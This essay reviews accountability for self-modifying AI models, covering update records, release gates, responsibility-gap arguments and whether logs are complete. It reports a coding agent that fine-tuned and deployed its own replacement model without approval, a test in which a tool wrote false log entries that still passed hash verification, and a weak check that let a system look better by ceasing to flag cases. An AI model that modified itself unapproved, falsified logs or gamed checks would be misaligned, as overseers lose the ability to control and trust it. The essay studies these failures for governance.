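The update crosses the threshold almost entirely because of the transfer rate. If the provider had measured only accuracy and false alarms, the total would have been 0.02 and the rule would not have required it to tell staff. The rule therefore works only if someone has thought in advance to measure the group that an update affects. It also requires no notice of the later update in the last column, because that update returns the transfer rate almost to its original level. But staff have just spent weeks getting used to the higher rate. A second comparison, with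 the version that users last learned about, would catch this change.

When the threshold is crossed, clinicians would see a short notice on the triage screen naming the patients affected, and could open a comparison with one tap. Auditors would get the full log. Clinicians would learn what has changed and for whom, but little about why. Ferrario and Hatherley accept this because they hold that a user can "say why" without a complete causal account, provided the user understands the basis of the difference well enough to act properly. They are therefore closer to the supporters of update records than Hatherley's original definition might suggest. A detailed record, filtered for each reader, could meet much of their demand.

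In another case, there is no such notice. Four days after the update, a junior doctor who has not heard about it keeps an elderly patient under observation instead of arranging a needed transfer, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can prove that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can prove that it trained its staff when the system arrived. Each therefore has a complete defense on paper, although neither can prove that the doctor knew what had changed. The proposed rule would require the provider to issue the notice and the hospital to acknowledge it. If the provider judged an update too small to announce, it would be answerable for that judgment.

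### Seeing inside a system without being able to govern it

The stroke case fits a more general argument by the communication scholar Mike Ananny and the AI researcher Kate Crawford. *Seeing without knowing* (2018) argues that, contrary to a common assumption, seeing inside a system is not enough to understand it, and understanding it is not enough to govern it. When Google's photo app labeled Black people as gorillas, engineers with full access to the system could not say exactly where the fault lay. Exposure also changes little if the organization does not fear embarrassment or if nobody has the power to make it act. An organization can hide something by disclosing too much, as when it answers a request for documents with hundreds of reams of paper. The log of a model that updates itself every few minutes could have the same effect without anyone intending it.

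Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the whole arrangement of people, institutions and software, not just the program. In the stroke case, that would include the scanner software, the retraining schedule, the staff training and the doctor's workload, most of which a log of weight changes would omit. Records can still be useful under their argument. They allow that access to code may be necessary for accountability, and one of their complaints is that code and training data give only a snapshot of a system that keeps learning. A record that preserves earlier versions supplies part of what a snapshot leaves out.

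### Whether reliability can replace explanation

Defenders of opaque systems can reply that the doctor does not need to know why the diagnosis changed. According to computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing the result of a computation if a reliable process produced it. If tests show that the updated system is right more often than both the old version and the doctor, the doctor should accept y. On this view, update opacity is harmless as long as someone tests each version properly.

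Hatherley answers that reliability depends on which patients are counted. A system may outperform doctors across a whole population but do worse than them in one town or for one group of patients, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison over another. The work on compatibility also indicates that people don't necessarily make better decisions when they use a better system. The first point is partly an argument for better tests, since a separate trial on patients over 75 could show whether the stroke system had improved for them. Hatherley also says that clear proof of a system's superiority over experts is rare. That was a judgment about 2025, and it becomes less persuasive wherever systems improve and good trials confirm the improvement.

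The reliability reply is harder to defend for a model that keeps changing, because the evidence applies to the version that someone tested. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 even though the update had done well in the company's tests. Without fresh tests each time, the case for a self-modifying model has to rest on evidence that its way of updating is reliable, such as a long run of earlier updates that stayed reliable in use. One would look for that evidence in the update record. If the evidence is good, a doctor can reasonably rely on the system without an explanation, and the duty to justify that reliance moves to whoever vouched for the tests.

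### When an explanation shifts the blame

Explanations can also shift responsibility to the wrong party. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue that a system that gives reasons for its decisions appears to act for reasons, so people readily blame it when the reasons are bad. An explanation can also make the people affected seem to be in control. If a bank tells a rejected applicant that more collateral would have secured the loan, the rejection may look like the applicant's failure, even if they had no way to get more. Designers decide what the explanation contains, so they can use it to draw attention away from their own choices.

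The evidence for this is indirect. Lima and colleagues cite research in which people blamed AI systems that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges, and combine it with theories of how people assign blame. They report no experiment in which adding an explanation increased the blame placed on a system. The risk is still easy to see in the stroke case. Once the junior doctor has tapped to acknowledge a notice about patients over 75, the provider can argue that the doctor knew, although the notice did not include whether the recommendation for this patient was right. Lima and colleagues note that users may take on responsibility from designers because users are closest to the harmful decision.

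They don't reject explanations, but they prefer systems that people can understand from the start to explanations added afterwards. They want binding law to settle the duties of designers and users before anything goes wrong. They also support keeping records of the whole process, from the decision to build a system to its use. For self-modifying models, this suggests caution about having a model log its own reason for each self-edit. Those reasons would make the record easier to read, but a reviewer might come to treat the model as the author of the decision and forget the people who chose the scoring rule and let the model train on the result.

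## The view that accountability requires the power to refuse an update

In September 2026 Irregular, a company that studies the security of AI systems, published an experiment in which a coding agent replaced the model it ran on without being asked and without anyone having a chance to object. A log could have recorded every step, but people who tie accountability to control think such a log comes too late, because it describes a change that no person decided to make. They think people can properly answer for an update only if one of them could have stopped it before it went live.

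### An agent that replaced its own model

The experiment used two copies of the same open-weights model, which anyone can download. One copy powered a coding agent that did routine software maintenance. The other powered the application the agent maintained, which translated plain-language requests into commands in kelp, a query language Irregular had invented for the experiment. At the start, the application got every test query wrong.

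The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. They did not mention training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code, the weights, and tools for testing, training and deployment. It could have tried to repair the software around the model, perhaps by adding a guide to kelp to the application's instructions. Instead it identified the shared model as the source of the problem, fine-tuned it and deployed the result. The application and the coding agent loaded the model from the same file, so the next coding agent to start would also run on the new weights.

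Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had training tools and access to the weights, and less likely when the problem had a clear fix in the application. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code hinted at it, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update. A company can therefore lower the risk by restricting access, but it can't assume that an agent will leave the weights alone just because nobody mentioned them. Irregular showed that such updates could also make a model retain sensitive information or lose a learned safeguard, and every service that used the shared model inherited the change.

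A company might have good reasons to let an agent train models and deploy software. Those permissions do not by themselves allow the agent to train its own replacement and put it into use. Irregular therefore recommends separate controls on whether a task permits any change to the model and on who evaluates and approves the resulting model.

An update record could list the old version, the new version, the training data and the time, but its "authorization" field would be blank or name the person who assigned the maintenance task. Supporters of update records can reply that whoever gave the agent its access remains answerable. That seems right, and it counts against the strongest form of the control view, which holds that a late log preserves no accountability. Such a log could identify the person who granted access and help the company restore the old file, although whether restoring weights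 also restores earlier behavior is unsettled. But someone who granted access months earlier could not tell an investigator what evidence had justified this update, because nobody had looked at any.

### Conditions for a justified release

Azarang argues that knowing a version's origin (provenance) or its links to other versions (traceability) cannot stop a release, but checking whether the evidence warranted the release (justifiability) can. This check blocks any release that violates one of four conditions. The table adds an example of how an update to a self-modifying model might violate each condition.

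| Condition | What it requires | Possible violation |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact continuity | The file that passed the tests is the file that goes live | The model edits its weights again after the tests |
| Behavioral continuity | The model version, instructions, tools, information sources and settings are the ones the tests covered | The weights stay the same, but someone rewrites the instructions |
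| Evidence continuity | The test results come from this combination and not from a predecessor | The company reuses last week's scores |
| Authority continuity | A person entitled to approve this version for this use did so, in the right order relative to the evidence | The approval predates the tests |

The update in the kelp experiment would have failed the last condition even if the new model had passed every test. The conditions also need a list of permitted differences. Some settings are supposed to change when a company moves a model from a test environment to a live one for release, so a strict check without this list would block every release.

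Azarang then grades release processes by what stands between a new version and its users.

| Depth | What a release requires |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Approval by an entitled person, with no evidence required |
| 2 | An automated test, with nothing to tie its result to an exact version |
| 3 | An automated test whose result refers to the hash of the tested version |
| 4 | The same, plus an approval that refers to that hash |

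An agent that can deploy its own model directly is at depth 0. The forgetting budget that Hoy and Celik added to SEAL would reach depth 2, or depth 3 if the log tied each score to a hash of the tested weights. Depth 2, a test without an approver, does not really rank above depth 1, an approval without evidence, because they protect against different failures. Even depth 4 is a formal standard that cannot show whether the approver considered or understood the evidence.

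Most companies would build such a process on commercial or open-source platforms, so Azarang read the documentation of 47 such platforms to see what they record by default. Twenty are for building and releasing software, and 27 are for serving AI models or agents.

| Record kept by default | Software release platforms (20) | Model and agent platforms (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the released file | 5 | 7 |
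| Who approved the release, and when | 13 | 8 |
| Where the build or model came from | 0 | 11 |
| Hash of everything that determines behavior | 0 | 0 |

Sixteen of the model and agent platforms give all or most of the combination a permanent version number, but what that number refers to can change. On one platform, a customer can edit the rules that route requests, so that a different model answers while the deployment keeps its old identity. A hash of the full combination would change in that case.

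Approval records are weaker on model and agent platforms, where self-modifying models would make them most necessary. Fourteen of the 27 platforms keep no record of approvals, usually because they have no approval step separate from deployment. The most complete record among the 27 is off by default, and a customer who turns it on later can't recover records of earlier approvals. Another platform stores only the name of the last person to edit an entry, so an investigator could mistake someone who corrected a typo for the approver.

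Azarang also compared what 30 public software projects declared about their releases with what their published files could prove. None declared depth 4. Fifteen were included because they used tools that attest to the origin of a release, and all fifteen declared depth 3. Only seven published files that allowed a check, and five of those had done what they declared.

These results concern documents and ordinary software releases. A platform may record more or less than its documentation describes, and no project in the sample had an agent that updated its own weights. It is still fairly safe to apply the platform survey to self-modifying models, because they would probably run on the same platforms and lack the same records. The survey gives no evidence about whether companies with deeper gates release fewer harmful updates. Azarang also did not check whether approvals came after the evidence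 they relied on, and no platform in the survey makes that comparison.

### Freezing the weights and editing the instructions

A more drastic way to keep the power to refuse is to allow only changes that a person can read. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that improve with experience, divides what such an agent can change into its assets (such as memory and tools), its architecture (the software and workflow around the model), and the model's weights. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, argues that lenders should freeze the weights and let the system rewrite only its harness, which consists of its instructions, the logic by which it calls tools, and the way these parts fit together. A system under this rule can improve itself, but its model is not self-modifying.

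The argument depends on what a supervisor knows how to review. An edit to the harness is a difference between two texts, with a cause and a test result, and the lender can undo it by restoring the old text. Akhtyamov argues that a weight update is continuous and does not break down into changes that anyone could name.

The edits that Fan and colleagues collected complicate this claim, since their model changed its weights with a few lines of code that anyone could compare and reverse. But a reader can understand such a line without being able to predict its effect. A compliance officer learns nothing from "Add 0.5 to this setting in every layer" about how the model will treat a loan applicant, but learns a good deal from "ignore ownership stakes below 40%". The better argument for freezing weights is therefore that people can more often foresee what an edit to the harness will do. This advantage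 shrinks when a language model interprets the instructions, because it may not follow them as a reader would expect.

Akhtyamov tested the approach in a simulation of a lender's compliance checks. Each alert concerns a name that matches some warning, such as a political office or bad press, and a chain of company ownership. Under the original rule, the system flags an alert if the type of match qualifies and the person holds at least 25% of the company through the first link in the chain. Partway through, the regulator reinterprets the rule. The threshold might rise to 40%, for example, and the old harness then raises too many false alarms. A program proposes edits, and a gate admits an edit only if it meets both of these conditions on past cases:

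(b − c)/n − 1.96·s > 0

newly wrong cases / previously right cases ≤ 0.005

Here b is the number of errors the edit corrects, c the number of new errors of the same kind, n the number of cases where that kind of error is possible, and s the standard error of (b − c)/n. The first condition requires an improvement too large to attribute to chance. The second limits how much the edit can harm cases the system already handles correctly.

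One rejected edit shows why the gate needs both conditions. After a change in the rule, the program proposed that the system stop treating formal designations, one of the five types of match, as grounds for a flag. Among 4,561 cases that the system should have cleared, this removed 287 false alarms and added 4. The improvement was 6.2 percentage points, with a lower limit of 5.5, so the edit met the first condition. But it would have made the system wrong on 864 (12.9%) of the 6,696 cases it had been getting right. The limit was 0.5%, so the gate rejected the edit.

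Over 90 runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed edits, and none of the 144 increased errors on a reserved set of past cases. Akhtyamov then replaced the gate with a simpler check that accepted any edit that reduced visible errors in recent cases. This check admitted 550 edits, 309 of them harmful, and in 49 of the 90 runs the system ended up missing more than a tenth of the cases it should have flagged. In the simulation, analysts review every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones, so a system that stops flagging cases appears to improve. In one setting, the system's false alarm rate matched that of a correct system, but it missed about 80% of the cases that mattered.

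This experiment supports the control view quite directly. Every run, including those with the weaker check, wrote a hash-chained log, and all 540 logs passed verification. The records of the harmful changes were as complete and free of tampering as those of the good ones.

The simulation has large gaps, though. No language model made the decisions or proposed the edits, and the program could always choose from a library that included the right repair. Akhtyamov did not simulate human approval. The reserved cases were alternate items from the same stream that the gate used, so the absence of harmful edits is unsurprising, and the comparison with the weaker check is more informative. The design also offers no protection if a lender rents its model from a provider that changes the weights while the harness stays fixed, even if the provider discloses the change.

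### A person at the point of release

*Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) proposes a process that allows changes to a model's weights only as a last resort. The tool it describes, Tantular Cyber, runs on the user's own computer and checks program code for security flaws. Conventional scanning software determines which flaws to report, and a small language model explains them in Indonesian. To improve the explanations, the developers would first reword the model's instructions, then change the evidence they give it, then fine-tune it with LoRA, and only then edit its weights directly. They would move to a more invasive method only if the less invasive ones proved insufficient, and a direct weight edit would have to beat both a new prompt and a LoRA update on the same test items.

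In the kelp experiment, one agent held all the powers that this process divides among four parties. A proposer, which may be an AI system, sees only development examples and cannot touch the live product. An operator runs the approved jobs. An independent evaluator holds the hidden test items and does the grading. A review board then decides whether to release the new version, offer it as an option or reject it. No board member can be the only reviewer of their own research. Before anyone considers a candidate's quality scores, the candidate must leak no planted secrets, do no worse overall on the safety checks and leave the scanners' findings identical. The evaluator sets the remaining thresholds before seeing results, which makes it harder to lower them for a favored candidate.

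Ghifiardi and Rachman report that the loop has not yet run and that no fine-tuned version of their model exists. The first cycle will change only instructions and evidence, so it won't test whether the board can judge a change to the weights.

However, they have already used a similar rule to refuse a change. A shorter set of instructions raised the share of explanations that matched the evidence from 56% to 72%, but it made the suggested remedy worse in 12 paired comparisons and better in none, so they rejected it. When they later examined the outputs, they found that 8 of the 80 explanations cited no evidence and that the original scoring had left these out. Counting them as failures lowered the 72% to 65%. A board that looked only at the original score would have thought the change much better than it was.

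Ghifiardi and Rachman also found that weights can change without passing through any gate. While they were comparing models, Ollama, the program running the models, automatically converted two of them to new files when it first loaded them. The old files answered the first requests, and the new files answered the rest. One of the new files was identical to the weights of Tantular's own model, so the test partly compared that model with itself. The test software had recorded hashes only at the start, so the report listed files that were no longer in use. No operator had initiated the change, and the researchers could not have refused it because they did not know about it.

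The proposed remedy is to record the hashes before and after every request and to exclude a run if anything changes. That protects a test after the fact. In a live product, the equivalent would be to stop answering whenever the weights did not match the approved version. Serving software made the conversion, not a model updating itself, but the lesson probably carries over, because an approval gate has no effect on an update that bypasses it.

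The tool also has a safeguard that works even if people misjudge an update. The language model cannot add, remove or alter a finding, so a bad update could spoil the explanations but could not hide a security flaw. Restricting what a model may decide gives people some control even when they fail to refuse a bad update.

### What the power to refuse costs

Freezing a model's weights rules out a kind of learning that has made models more accurate, as SEAL's self-edits and some of the code edits in Fan and colleagues' experiments did. A company could still put new facts into the frozen model's instructions or memory, but it could not give the model an ability that instructions cannot convey. Akhtyamov accepts this limit and would leave such tasks to engineers. Freezing the weights is reasonable for a lender, which needs consistent decisions more than new abilities, but it would be harder to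 justify for a research assistant whose users want it to get better at unfamiliar problems.

Waiting for a person also leads to more errors when the version in use is already wrong. Akhtyamov compared the gated program with an engineer who installs a perfect repair 2,000 cases after the rule changes. When the threshold rose to 40%, the engineer's delay led to 295 more errors than an immediate repair would have, compared with 82 more for the program's search. In the hardest setting the engineer did better, with 408 extra errors to the program's 500. The 2,000-case delay is an assumption, so these figures show only that the better option depends on how fast people respond and how difficult the repair is.

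A gate can also reject good updates. In the hardest setting, replacing the faulty check changed the output on so many cases that random errors alone pushed the correct repair over the 0.5% limit. The gate rejected that repair 24 times, and five of the ten runs never recovered. With a limit of 1%, all ten recovered. No harmful edit got through at either limit, so the experiment does not show how much protection a company would lose by raising the limit.

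More fundamentally, the gate depended on people to decide what counted as a correct answer. When Akhtyamov left the past cases labeled under the old rule, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that were exactly right. Somebody had to write the regulator's new interpretation as a rule and relabel the past cases with it. If that person had misunderstood the regulator, the gate would have admitted edits that reproduced the misunderstanding. The weaker check that let through 309 harmful edits also had the power to refuse, and it refused 4,803 proposals, but it used a poor measure of success.

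This dependence narrows the dispute between the control view and the supporters of update records. If a person may set the test and the limits in advance instead of approving each update, the power to refuse looks much like the broad decision for which Kroll would hold people answerable. Accountability then depends on whether they could tell what they were permitting. In the lender's case they could, because the program had a short list of possible edits and someone could have written out every version it might reach. Nobody could make such a list for a model free to rewrite billions of weights, so advance approval of its updates would rest almost entirely on the tests.

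## The dispute over whether anyone is responsible for what a learning machine does

A company can test an update carefully, approve it properly and still release a model that does something nobody expected. Supporters of update records assume that somebody must answer for the result. Philosophers have disputed that assumption since 2004, when Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that nobody deserves blame for some of the harm that learning machines cause.

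### Matthias's argument

With most machines, people can work out whom to blame by asking who could have foreseen what happened. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows that candles can start fires. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user would expect that. Matthias argues that this method fails once a machine keeps learning while in use.

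1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they could know how it would behave and could control it.
2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, in response to people and situations that its maker never encounters.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator can therefore predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
4. Close supervision often cannot make up for this, because the machine works too fast or has information that the supervisor lacks.
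5. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the harm it causes. Society is unlikely to give up such machines, so it faces a responsibility gap.

In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator system that learns traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall overall, but could not have predicted this wait. The system learns by trying alternatives, some of which turn out badly, so its maker has to permit errors. Matthias also considers programs that write other programs, where the designer loses even more control and creates "a machine that programs itself". SEAL's self-edits and the code edits that Fan and colleagues collected are recent examples that come close to this.

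Suppose the update that led the hospital intruder's coding assistant to help with break-ins came from a self-edit based on forty conversations about network repairs, none of which mentioned an intrusion. A perfect record would identify the forty users, the engineer who wrote the scoring rule, the model version that wrote the self-edit, and the employee who approved the update after it passed every test. Investigators could establish what each contributed and still find nobody who could have foreseen the result. The record might help the defense, since the test results would show that everyone had reason to think the update was safe.

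A record can also defeat this excuse. If earlier entries show that two updates based on similar conversations made the assistant less likely to refuse, the company should have expected trouble from the next such update. Matthias's argument is therefore most persuasive when a kind of failure happens for the first time.

The claim about control is also weaker for weight updates than for elevators. The elevator learns while it carries passengers, but a company can usually apply an update to a copy of a model and test that copy before putting it into use. The company then controls whether the model in use changes, even if it cannot predict everything the new version will do. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning, but treats this as a separate matter. Several replies to his argument start from a similar point.

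### Tracing an outcome to someone who understood

One reply comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners demanded "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that a person can be present, and even help to cause an outcome, without having this kind of control, as when someone's job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. They propose two conditions for such control. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

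According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, that person must also know enough about what the system can and cannot do, realize that others may rightly hold them responsible for it, and be able to live up to that role. The same person must meet all of these requirements. If a car company's designers know how to prevent a crash but don't care to, and its drivers care but don't know how, nobody qualifies.

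An update record can help to find the right person. It can show that the employee who approved an update had completed the relevant training, opened the test results and written down a reason. These entries are evidence that the employee understood the update, but a more detailed log would not help an employee who did not understand it. A company could check understanding beforehand by asking approvers to predict how an update will change the model's answers to a set of requests, and logging their predictions next to the results. Whether approvers could keep this up as updates multiply is a separate problem. When people approve what they lack the capacity to understand, the result is known as a responsibility vacuum.

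The tracking condition may be harder for a self-modifying model to meet. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suspect that many learning systems that can reprogram themselves could not be under meaningful human control, because they might change in ways that no longer demonstrably follow the reasons of their designers, regulators and users. The two had no system like SEAL to examine, and a model allowed to change itself only within tested limits might do better than they expected.

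Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also warn against looking for the responsible person too close to the accident. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, the legal process focused on the operator inside, who could have intervened. They argue that Uber and the Arizona authorities also bore some responsibility, Uber because it chose to test features on public roads before they were safe, and the authorities because they made the tests possible. A log of the car's software would not have contained either decision. An update record could similarly omit the decision to sell a self-updating assistant to hospitals.

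### Responsibility for starting the machine

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think a manager can be culpable for putting a car on the road while knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behavior. In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) develops a similar idea with a thought experiment. A car factory runs without people, except that someone has to press a button to begin each production cycle. One day a part is missing, so the robots redesign the car and make a substitute from other parts. The finished car differs from the blueprint.

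The person who pressed the button did not foresee the redesign, and Calderonio allows that blaming them for everything that follows may be too much. But they chose to start the factory and knew it would adapt without anyone's approval. Calderonio applies the same reasoning to a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that kills the wrong person. The commander could have left it switched off and could foresee that it might make mistakes, so they can be to blame even though this particular mistake was unforeseeable.

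One objection is that the commander delegated the task to the weapon, much as an employer delegates work to an employee. Calderonio replies that delegation transfers responsibility only when the other party can accept or refuse, and a program cannot refuse to start. Another objection compares the machine to a grown child, whose parents are no longer responsible for what the child does. Calderonio replies that a child becomes independent, but an AI system always needs someone to activate it and give it a task.

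This last claim is less convincing for a self-modifying model. In Irregular's experiment, people started the coding agent but asked it only to fix an application, and the agent began the training itself. A scheduled program could also start each update long after the person who wrote the schedule had left the company. There is always some earlier human act, but the further back it is, the less that person may have known about what they were starting. An electrician who connects the factory to the grid is also necessary for everything it makes, but nobody would blame the electrician for a faulty car, because the electrician didn't knowingly take a risk as the person who pressed the button did.

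The argument needs a standard for which risks are acceptable, because everyone who releases software knows that it may contain errors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a proposal by Simpson and Müller that compares AI to bridges. No one is culpable for a bridge's collapse if its builders took all reasonable precautions and made the risk as low as was technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers would end up judging their own work, and that AI, unlike bridges, has no settled standard of care. Self-modifying models add another difficulty, since a precaution that was reasonable at release may be inadequate ten updates later.

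An update record could help apply such a standard if it included an entry for the decision to let the model update itself. The entry would list who made the decision, the risks they knew of, the limits they set and the deadline for reviewing them. Records of individual updates can easily omit this decision because it comes before all of them.

### Accepting responsibility without control

People can also take on responsibility for things they do not control, as when someone guarantees a friend's loan. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, describe scholars who want designers to willingly accept responsibility for any harm their systems cause. Some extend this to the people who supervise or use the systems, particularly in the military. A record suits this approach because a signed and dated acceptance shows who made the commitment and what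 it covered.

Promising to answer for a harm doesn't make someone guilty of causing it. A company could also pay a junior employee to sign for updates they have no power to stop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people legally responsible when they lack the relevant kind of control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court. Voluntarily accepting responsibility works better for explaining and repairing harm than for assigning blame, and it works best when the person who signs has the money or authority to do something about the harm.

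Sometimes there may be no person left to hold responsible. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and causes harm years after its owner has died. They suggest borrowing from maritime law, which lets a court seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach. A court could similarly seize the agent's money or shut down its software. If the agent had modified itself since the harm, the court would need to know that the version now running descended from the one that caused it. A reliable update record could show this, although it would not make the agent a suitable target for blame.

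### Which kinds of responsibility a record supports

These replies often seem to conflict because they concern different kinds of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, and they discuss the duty to repair harm mainly as a matter of legal liability. The table lists the four gaps and this duty.

| Responsibility | How a gap arises | What an update record can contribute |
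|---|---|---|
| Blame (culpability gap) | Nobody could have predicted or prevented the harm, so everyone has an excuse | Evidence of what each person knew and did, which may confirm the excuse |
| Duty to explain to other people (moral accountability gap) | A doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis | The reasons for releasing an update, but not for the diagnosis |
| Duty to explain to the public (public accountability gap) | An agency relies on experts or contractors whose work the public cannot examine | Material for a court or regulator to examine, if it has access |
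| Duty to prevent harm (active responsibility gap) | Engineers or managers do not see prevention as their job, or lack the ability or motivation to do it | A named person for each task, and warnings from earlier updates if someone reads them |
| Duty to repair harm | Victims cannot find anyone who has to compensate them | The version involved and the company that released it |

An update record is most useful for public explanation and repair, which don't require that anyone foresaw the harm, and least useful for blame when nobody could have foreseen it. The law can make a company pay without proof of fault, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci caution that compensation alone may do little to prevent harm, because a rich company can treat it as a business expense.

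Blame can also be hard to assign when many people each contribute a little to an outcome, because outsiders may be unable to tell who did what. This is called the problem of many hands. It doesn't depend on learning, and it affected bureaucracies and corporations long before AI. A good record addresses this problem by linking each contribution to a person, but it doesn't address Matthias's problem.

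The public seems to separate these kinds of responsibility too. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha ran two experiments on bail decisions, each with 200 people. Participants expected both AI systems and humans to justify themselves and blamed them about equally, but assigned humans much more of the responsibility for carrying out the task and overseeing it. This is evidence about what people expect, not about who is responsible, and none of the systems modified itself.

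### The Accountability Horizon theorem

In April 2026 two researchers tried to show mathematically when a responsibility gap must appear. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, set four requirements for dividing responsibility among the members of a group of people and AI agents:

- Only members who affected the outcome can bear responsibility for it.
- No member's share can exceed the probability with which that member could have foreseen the outcome.
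- At least one member must bear more than a trivial share.
- The shares must add up to 100%.

The theorem applies to loops in which people and AI agents influence one another. Each AI agent has an autonomy score between 0 and 1. The score multiplies the proportion of its behavior that falls outside what people would approve by the proportion of its beliefs that its supervisor cannot infer. Let Λ be the lowest score among the AI agents in such loops, and n the number of members, human and artificial, in the smallest loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can foresee certain outcomes of the loop with a probability above 1 − Λ. The shares can then add up to at most n(1 − Λ), so a complete division requires:

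n(1 − Λ) ≥ 1, or Λ ≤ 1 − 1/n

This limit, called the Accountability Horizon, is about 0.667 for a loop of three. In the paper's example of an automated trading system, the lowest score is 0.621, so the shares could total up to 1.137, which is enough to cover all the responsibility. If the lowest score rises to 0.700, the shares can total only 0.900, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

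Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that audit trails cannot close this gap, because the trails change neither what caused the outcome nor what anyone could foresee. A record that helped a supervisor predict the model's behavior would narrow the gap, but they count that as a reduction in the model's autonomy. Their conclusion therefore covers records that people consult after the harm, not records that improve decisions beforehand.

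Some self-updating models fit the theorem better than others. Cursor's Composer learns from users, who then react to what it has learned, so it forms a loop with them. In SEAL, people supply the passages and the scoring rule, but the model does not influence them in return during a run. The theorem sets no limit on such a one-way system, however autonomous it is, so it does not show that somebody is responsible for everything a model does after rewriting itself alone.

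The theorem also assumes that the pattern of influence stays fixed during the period under study, that people follow fixed habits, and that the loop settles into a stable state. These assumptions could roughly hold between two updates, but they are doubtful over a long series, because users adjust to new versions and successive changes may build on one another without settling. Tibebu and Shemtaga leave changing patterns of influence to later work and exclude loops that do not settle. They checked their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated systems, which tests whether the mathematics is consistent but not whether it describes any real product.

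The limit on foresight is even more questionable. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1% chance of killing someone on the way home, and does. Under the second requirement, the driver could bear at most 1% of the responsibility and the rest might belong to nobody, so the same gap can appear without any AI. Tibebu and Shemtaga rule out such cases below their threshold by assuming that the foresight of everyone who contributed adds up to at least 100%. Most people would say that the driver is fully responsible for taking an unreasonable risk, and Calderonio would judge the commander the same way.

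Another difficulty is that the AI agents have shares too. If only people and organizations can be accountable, a loop with one person in it fails as soon as Λ is above zero. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how much autonomy a company can safely give a model, but it does show how much the impossibility depends on dividing responsibility among individuals. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if the group as a whole need only have caused the outcome together. The company behind the coding assistant could then answer for the tests, limits and approvals that its employees had divided among themselves. The hospital might be able to get an explanation or compensation even though nobody would know which employee to blame.

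## Whether update records are complete and match the model in use

If the hospital sues the company behind the coding assistant, both sides will rely on the company's update record. The record is reliable evidence only if its entries are true, no update is missing, and it describes the version the hospital was using. A hash chain can't establish any of this, because it only reveals changes made to entries after they were recorded.

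### Unaltered, true and complete logs

A log has integrity if nobody has altered it, is true if the events in it happened as described, and is complete if it leaves out no relevant event. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, borrows part of this distinction from financial auditing, where auditors check separately that recorded events took place and that none are missing from the books.

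In Zhao's example, a firm lets an AI agent email documents to outsiders and tells its clients that a person approves every such email. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, it passes every check, and it lists three emails. But the mail gateway, which another team runs, delivered four from the agent's account. The auditor cannot tell from these records whether the agent sent the fourth email outside its usual route, the log lost an entry, or a person used the same account.

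Zhao proves that signing and hashing a log cannot show that it is complete. Suppose an update record lists three approved updates. The model may have made only those three, or it may also have made a fourth that nobody approved and that was never logged. The log and its hashes are identical in both cases, so someone who has only the log cannot justify the claim that a person approved every update. Zhao's proof concerns the actions of agents, but it also applies to model updates because it does not depend on what kind of action is missing.

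A company's claim that every update that reached users was approved is easier to disprove than to prove. A single unapproved update disproves it, provided the log of approvals has no gaps. To prove it, the company needs an independent record made at a point that every update has to pass. If a storage failure has destroyed an hour of approvals, Zhao thinks the auditor should report that the question can't be decided, rather than that someone broke the rule.

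Zhao also wants companies to make their claims precise before anyone opens the log. For example, "A person approves every update" could become "In March, a listed reviewer approved the exact hash of each new version before any hospital used it". The company would then name the records that could settle the claim and who writes each one. Zhao invented the email case as a teaching example and has not tested the method in a real audit.

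### Who writes the record

Zhao's proof assumes that the party under investigation may leave things out but never invents them. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested both omission and invention. They added a hash chain to a coding tool's log of its own work, then made the tool write false entries. In 14 runs the tool left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model hadn't produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

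Logs can also lose entries without anyone intending to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding tool, accepts one command per reply. When a model sent several at once, the tool rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Because of this and a similar fault, the logs of 19 of 28 runs were missing commands, with no sign of a gap. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

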